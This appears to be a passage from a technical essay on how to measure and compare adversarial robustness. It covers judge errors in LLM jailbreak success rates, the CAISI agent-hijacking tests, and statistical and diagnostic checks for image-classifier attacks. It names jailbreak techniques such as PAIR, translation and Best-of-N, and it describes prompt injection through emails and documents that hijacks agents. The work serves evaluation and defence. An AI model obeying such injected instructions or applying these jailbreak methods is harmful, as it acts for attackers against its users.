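Let α be the true success rate for single replies. A judge has a true positive rate t, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and a false positive rate f, the share of harmless replies that it flags. Harmful replies make up a share α of the total and contribute tα to the flagged replies. Harmless ones make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute f(1 − α). The expected measured rate is therefore

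$$m=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and a judge is equally accurate on both. The true and false positive rates below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
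| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Systems A and B each give 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. The judge flags 38 of A's harmful replies and 8 of its harmless ones, for a measured attack success rate of 46%. For B it flags 45 and 15, for a measured rate of 60%. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most of those on A are missed successes and most of those on B are false alarms. If B's true rate fell to 45%, B would be the safer system, but its measured rate would still be 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 57%, above A's 46%.

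Solving the equation for α gives (m − f)/(t − f), which returns 50% for both systems in the table. An evaluator could use this formula to correct the measured rates, but would need separate values of t and f for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies rarely report a judge's performance by system. They cite one study whose developers noticed that two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

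Real judges' errors can be just as one-sided. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 1,148 replies from four models. The judge counted 212 refusals as compliance and missed only 10 cases of real compliance. It was right 81% of the time, but its labels gave an average vulnerability of 0.477, compared with 0.301 from the human labels.

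Repeated sampling greatly increases the effect of false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 harmless replies to the same request 98% of the time. A model that never gave harmful help would then appear to fail on almost every request.

### *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels. The labeled replies came from four open-weight models given 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set. The models faced five kinds of attack, counting plain requests as one kind. People rated each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. A check of 90 labels found 95% agreement on whether the reply was harmful.

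The study looked at three ways in which test conditions can differ from those in which developers validated the judges:

- the attack can distort the model's output;
- a new model may write in a different style;
- some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence.

All three affected accuracy. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, the judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). For plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

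Moving the judges' thresholds didn't fix this. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate harmful from harmless replies across all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

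These figures measure a judge's accuracy on difficult cases, not across a whole evaluation. To save effort, the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easily recognised plain refusals. The human labels also counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that counts only useful help as harmful would disagree with some of those labels even when it was correct by its own criterion.

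In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, had the highest measured success rate. It dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

This correction may be too harsh, because it counts only one flagged reply per request. If precision is 20% and an attack produces five flagged replies to a request, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming independence. An attack that makes thousands of attempts can often produce several flagged replies per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting more than one, but it did not test whether the judges' errors change the ranking of models.

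### Whether the judge changes which model wins

The results from Nguyen and colleagues allow that test on a small scale. They ran eight jailbreaks on three models with 50 requests each. These are the average success rates of four of the jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (automated refinement) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
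| DeepInception (fictional story) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the eight jailbreaks, translation ranks first under the first two judges and last under the third. In a sample of 50 replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

The order of the models is much more stable. The next table averages over all eight jailbreaks.

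| Model | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

On average across attacks, Llama 2 is the most robust model and Vicuna the least under every judge. But under PAIR alone, Llama 2 is the most vulnerable of the three according to the classifier (60%) and the least vulnerable according to the Qwen3 judge (8%), so a study that used only PAIR could have ranked it last or first depending on the judge.

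A larger comparison also suggests that model rankings are stable across judges. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword judge and a language-model judge. Success rates were higher under the keyword judge, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. This is strong agreement, though many of the 79 models could still swap places with others ranked close to them.

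Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of an individual pair of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The gap between the judges' success rates varied by model and reached 24 points, even though all four models compared were derived from Mistral 7B. A gap that size could easily reverse a ranking if it is much larger for one model than for another.

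### The requests and the settings

Some requests in published test sets aren't harmful, so a model that answers them gets a worse score without being less safe. The 160 requests from the study of 17 jailbreaks were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it for one request and clearly wouldn't for two. The other seven were borderline.

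The mix of prompts affects attack success rates even when people judge the replies. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) had people rate replies from several leading models to prompts in English and Mexican Spanish. The choice of prompt explained more of the variation in attack success than the choice of model. The models' ranking by resistance was still consistent across two generations, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most resistant of the newer models and Pixtral Large the least.

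Small test sets add random error. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many studies use 100 requests or fewer. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran 250 trials on each of seven models and found a statistically significant difference in 14 of the 21 pairs of models. It did not correct for running 21 tests.

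Technical details that papers often leave out can affect the success rate as much as the choice of model. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups, varying details such as the numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it was 47% without a system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They also warn that a model may have a low rate because it refuses too much. A model that refused every request would have a success rate of zero but be useless, so they want evaluators to also report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

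They also present arguments against their own position. Small test sets make research affordable and are good enough when the difference between two methods is large. Automated judges are imperfect, but they are improving and nothing else works at this scale. Image generation advanced quickly even though its measures often disagreed with human perception. These arguments support using attack success rates to develop new methods, where a researcher can discard a bad idea later. They give less support for claiming that one of two similar models is safer.

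### A government comparison of current models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US standards institute NIST. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how an official evaluator handles these choices. The report compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, with other Chinese and US models.

One CAISI test measured agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which hidden instructions in an email, calendar event or document make an AI agent do something for the attacker. CAISI used a separate development set to pick the most successful of 31 public attacks for each model, task and type of document, then measured that attack's success rate on new scenarios. Because CAISI applied the same rule to every model, the rates estimate comparable quantities. Choosing the attack on separate data also keeps lucky results on the test scenarios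 from influencing the choice.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so it had the lowest possible score, zero, and ranked first or joint first. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and plotted the success rate against the number of attacks tried. GLM-5.2 took more attempts to hijack than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models, so the public attacks alone would have overstated its robustness. The second test covered only one attacker task and one type of document, with five runs. NIST describes an earlier case where an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but did far worse against attacks developed specifically for it. Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly failed in the same way under adaptive attacks.

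CAISI also tested whether the models refused harmful requests about cyberattacks and biology. It recorded how much relevant detail each reply contained as well as whether the model complied, and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed. A success rate based only on compliance would have missed this. CAISI used models to grade whether replies were fully compliant but does not report their error rates for each model, so the graders may have been less accurate on some models than on others.

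The US models ran with the extra safeguards their developers add around them, and the open-weight models ran without any. This compares the products fairly as people would use them, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. CAISI also notes that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a low success rate for prompt-based attacks doesn't mean the model is hard to misuse.

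A later VentureBeat comparison found that leading developers use different benchmarks for prompt injection, which makes the companies' own figures harder to compare. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, found that testing models with both single prompts and whole conversations produced a different ranking from either test alone.

### Red teaming as proof that a flaw exists

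Many people who attack models aren't trying to rank them. Red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, began largely as a way to collect examples. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof", and they don't apply their two conditions to work that isn't meant to measure anything.

One harmful reply disproves the claim that a model always refuses harmful requests, whether the attacker needed one try or 10,000 and whether or not the request was typical. A person still has to check the reply, because an automated judge may have flagged nonsense as harmful, but nobody needs to know the judge's error rate. The developer can then work on the flaw without knowing how any other model would have behaved.

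The same example doesn't show which of two models is safer. If testers find a flaw in model A and none in model B, they may have spent more time on A or used attacks that suit it better. Counting flaws doesn't solve this, because ten variants of one weakness may matter less than a single weakness that can be exploited on every request. To rank the models from such findings, the testers would have to decide which requests matter, put the same effort into attacking both models and check the verdicts on each. The ranking would then have to meet both of the conditions that an existence proof can ignore.

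## Checks that make a comparison trustworthy

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, so it is much easier to show that a model is weak than that it is strong.

### Rejecting a weaker model early

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new candidate model is more robust than an established one. If the candidate's accuracy under any attack, even a weak one, is below the established model's certified accuracy, the candidate is less robust. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 66.07% for a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A candidate whose accuracy on the same images falls to 60% after a few steps of PGD at that budget is less robust than that classifier.

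This argument holds only if the certificate is sound. Jung and Szyller cite earlier work in which attackers could exploit numerical errors to violate certificates, and Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

Most large models have no useful certificate, so developers usually have to compare two attack results. Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when they do:

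1. Attack the established model with the full 12,000-query ensemble and plot its robustness–perturbation curve.
2. Attack the candidate with the 4,000-query ensemble, using the same images and norm.
3. If the candidate's curve is lower at every budget, reject the candidate.
4. If the curves are close or overlap, resume the candidate's run up to 8,000 or 12,000 queries and compare again.

Stopping at step 3 is safe with respect to the candidate, because more queries can only lower its curve. In the paper's example, the candidate C9 and the established model C6 are both CIFAR-10 models attacked under ℓ∞. At 8/255, C9 keeps 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries, while C6 keeps 66.7% after 12,000. The developer can therefore discard C9 after a third of the full number of queries.

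The procedure cannot prove Scionis and colleagues' conclusion that C9 is less robust than C6 at every perturbation size. C6's 66.7% is also an upper bound, and an attack outside the ensemble might lower it below 36%. The conclusion holds only relative to the attacks in the suite. It is probably correct, though, because AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, also finds a 31-point gap between the two models.

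A poor suite of attacks can lead a developer to reject the more robust model. For example, a developer who used only FAB would have rejected the PGD-trained model from Mądry and his co-authors in favour of k-winners-take-all, which turned out to be far weaker. Before rejecting a candidate, the developer should therefore check the attack on the established model most carefully, because a failed attack would make that model look too strong.

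### Carlini's checklist

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of flaws that had already spoiled evaluations of defences. Much of it consists of simple tests that any competent attack should pass:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than a single step.
- A larger budget should raise the success rate, and a very large one should reduce the model to random guessing.
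- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference.
- A gradient-based attack should do better than random noise and gradient-free attacks, on nearly every image as well as on average.
- The attack should succeed against a similar model without the defence.

A violation points to a fault in the attack, regardless of the model. For example, the chest X-ray networks whose measured robustness rose with the budget fail the second test.

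Carlini and colleagues called the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warned against following it mechanically. They expected some useless defences to pass every item, and noted that some of the strongest defences of the time did not. They also urged developers to release their code and trained weights. Three researchers who examined the defences from one 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

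A year after the checklist appeared, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* showed that all thirteen defences it examined still failed, although their developers had tried to attack them adaptively. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) says that researchers mostly neglected such guidelines because they were difficult to apply, so it turns part of the advice into automated tests.

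### Six indicators of a failed attack

Each indicator detects one way in which a gradient-based attack can go wrong.

| Indicator | What it detects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points extremely close to the image | Average the loss over many random draws |
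| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Save and return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Attack the whole defence, with a loss that covers all its parts |
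| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The last indicator works because an attacker with no limit on how much it can change the image can turn it into one from any other class, so an adversarial example must exist. Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming fault, in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

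One recommended procedure starts by checking the gradients and the stability of the loss on a few images before the full attack. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If none of these explains a failure, the evaluator tries the attack without a perturbation budget.

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The table gives robust accuracies, and the "original" column comes from their own runs of the attacks the developers had used.

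| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Very noisy loss | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Loss varies from run to run | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
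| Detector of adversarial examples | Very small gradients | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Search stopped too early | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Robust accuracy fell by 32 to 94 percentage points, far more than chance could explain even with 100 images. An undefended control model scored 0% and an adversarially trained one scored 48%, and neither triggered any indicator.

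The APGD columns show why an automatic attack still needs these checks. Taking the lower of the two APGD results would have exposed four of the seven defences, but it would have left JPEG compression at 51%. The DLR loss, which fixes the problem with defensive distillation, does badly on deep neural rejection because that model often gives all labels nearly the same score, which makes the loss's denominator extremely small.

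Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six recent defences, five of them from RobustBench. The unconstrained attack failed on some images for every defence, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. The clearest warning sign was for a model by Stutz and colleagues that kept 90% accuracy at 8/255, where the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images tested. Scionis and colleagues include a CIFAR-10 model by Stutz that AutoAttack reduces to 0.0% at the same budget. If it is the same model, the warning was justified. For the other five defences, the unconstrained attack failed on only two to five images out of ten, and Pintor and colleagues don't present a stronger attack. Such failures are a reason to look for a stronger attack, but they don't show that the published score is wrong.

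The absence of alarms doesn't prove robustness either, as Pintor and colleagues stress. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies showed similar rises in loss and similar alignment between successive gradients. A smooth search shows that the attack is running properly, but not how robust the model is.

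### Planting an error for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. They modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each image, then check whether the attack finds one:

1. Take a test image and draw many random points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one on its edge.
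2. Keep all layers of the defended network except the last, and compute the features of these points.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points from the edge points without error.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from the test image. Any edge point is a valid adversarial example, so a sound attack should succeed.
5. Try a similar number of random alterations. If these succeed nearly as often, the test was too easy.

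Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to find the planted error at least 95% of the time. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. The attack used against one defence found the error only 4% of the time, because its code let part of the network keep adjusting during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the error every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

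The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but its users aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. On images the model already misclassified, the attack could therefore correct the mistake and raise the score. The planted problem can't reveal this error, because the modified model always starts with the right answer. In the other, random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be very informative.

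Four improved attacks also failed the test even though they had greatly reduced the robust accuracy of the defences they targeted. An attack that fails the test is therefore probably too weak to support a claim of robustness, but the adversarial examples it finds are still valid.

An evaluator comparing two models should plant errors in both and check how many the attack finds. If it finds 99% of them in one model and 40% in the other, it is probably also missing far more real errors in the second, and the two robust accuracy scores shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

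### Canaries in the training data

Jung and Szyller propose a different kind of audit. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors insert special examples, called canaries, into the training data and test what the finished model gives away about them. Their canaries are training images with deliberately wrong labels:

1. Train a reference model with the defence on the normal training data.
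2. For each image that this model classifies correctly, find the wrong label with the highest score. The margin m is the correct label's score minus that one.
3. Estimate how far an attack could reduce the margin:

$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

4. Take the images with the lowest values of s, usually 1% of the training set, and replace their labels with the wrong label from step 2. Leave the images unchanged.
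5. Train a new model on this data with the same defence.
6. Keep the canaries to which the new model gives the wrong label, and use PGD to search for a small alteration that brings back the correct one.

If the margin is 3 and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 150, then s at 8/255 is 3 − 0.031 × 150 = −1.7. A negative value predicts that an attack can cross the boundary.

A successful recovery shows that a small change can reverse an answer the model learned in training. This doesn't contradict any claim about an adversarially trained model, because a robust accuracy of 50% already allows for many such failures. But a recovery inside a certified model's certified radius would disprove the certificate.

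The table shows results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with 500 canaries each and a budget of 8/255. The attack success rate is measured on ordinary test images, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Canaries learned | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61.4% |
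| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |

Jung and Szyller emphasise that recovery rates are much higher than ordinary attack success rates and separate models with similar robust accuracies. But the gap between recovery and attack success comes partly from their choice of images near a decision boundary. They also tested similar images with correct labels. The PGD-trained model gave 23.8% of these the runner-up label, and PGD restored the correct label for 99.2% of those, with smaller alterations than the canaries needed.

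The recovery rates don't give a clear ranking either. PGD training looks the most vulnerable among learned canaries but the least vulnerable among all 500, where MART looks the most vulnerable. A low recovery rate may also mean that a model has memorised wrong labels more firmly, which few users would want. When Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each canary into the training data instead of one, the share that the model learned rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, and recovery fell from 65.6% to 35.9%.

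The audit is more informative for certified models. With randomized smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries, so some images had much weaker guarantees than the ordinary average suggests. For a network trained to have provable output bounds, about 4.6% of the canaries had a certified radius of zero. No attack recovered a canary within its certified radius, so the audit found no false certificate.

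An auditor also needs the training data and enough computing time to retrain the model, usually twice. The method therefore can't test a model when only its weights are available, and it evaluates a retrained model instead of the one people will use.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack gives slightly different scores on different sets of images. For a score p̂ on N images, the usual 95% interval, which *Safety Game* (2025) applies to language models, is

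$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

If a model's robust accuracy is 65% on 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.0151, or 65% ± 3.0 points. With 10,000 images the margin is 0.9 points, and with 100 it is 9.3. This formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 images withstands the attack, it gives 0% ± 0, as if the result were certain. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of language-model safeguards, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 runs from 0% to 3.7%.

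The confidence interval accounts only for randomness in which images were chosen. If a stronger attack exists, the model's true robust accuracy may be far below the interval's lower end.

Two models usually face the same images, which makes a comparison more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Suppose model 1 scores 65% and model 2 scores 62% on the same 1,000 images:

| | Model 2 withstands the attack | Model 2 fails |
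|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 withstands the attack** | 600 | 50 |
| **Model 1 fails** | 20 | 330 |

Both models were tested on the same images and give the same result on 930 of them, so McNemar's test uses only the 70 on which they disagree. If the models were equally robust, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than one time in a thousand. The paired interval for the lead is 3 ± 1.6 points. If the scores had come from different sets of images, the interval would be 3 ± 4.2 points, and the lead could easily be chance.

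The two scores alone aren't enough for this calculation. If model 1 had won 200 images and lost 170, the scores would still be 65% and 62%, but a lead this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Papers therefore need to publish the result for each image, or at least the two disagreement counts.

The test can also show that a small lead is weak evidence. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, C4 withstands the attack on 13 more of the 1,000 images than C6 does. That lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 40 images.

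A leaderboard involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes 45 pairwise comparisons and divides the 5% significance threshold by 45. A leaderboard of twenty models has 190 pairs, so the same correction would lower the threshold to 0.026%, and even the split of 50 to 20 would narrowly fail to reach significance.

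The checks above compare two finished models, but a claim that one training method is better than another also has to allow for variation between training runs. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) repeats the training and compares the AutoAttack scores of the two resulting groups of models. In Jung and Szyller's tests, three runs of TRADES that differed only in their random seed scored between 49.8% and 50.3%, so a half-point lead from a single run is weak evidence that a method is better.

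### What to report

To judge a comparison, readers need to know whether both robust accuracy figures estimate the same quantity and how far off each could be. Each check below rules out a specific mistake.

| What to report | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Threat model:** the norm, budget, image size, attacker's knowledge and number of tries | That a model is more robust when it only faced a weaker attacker |
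| **Attack and compute:** the code version, loss, steps, restarts and queries for each model, with the results of the failure checks | That a model is robust when the search failed or stopped too early |
| **Labels and denominator:** the source of the labels or the judge's error rates, any excluded inputs, and clean accuracy | That robustness differs when only the way of counting does |
| **Task:** the dataset, the question asked, and any model added to an encoder | That the winner on one task will also win on another |
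| **Uncertainty:** the number of inputs, the disagreement counts, the number of models compared and the number of training runs | That a lucky sample or training run is a real advantage |
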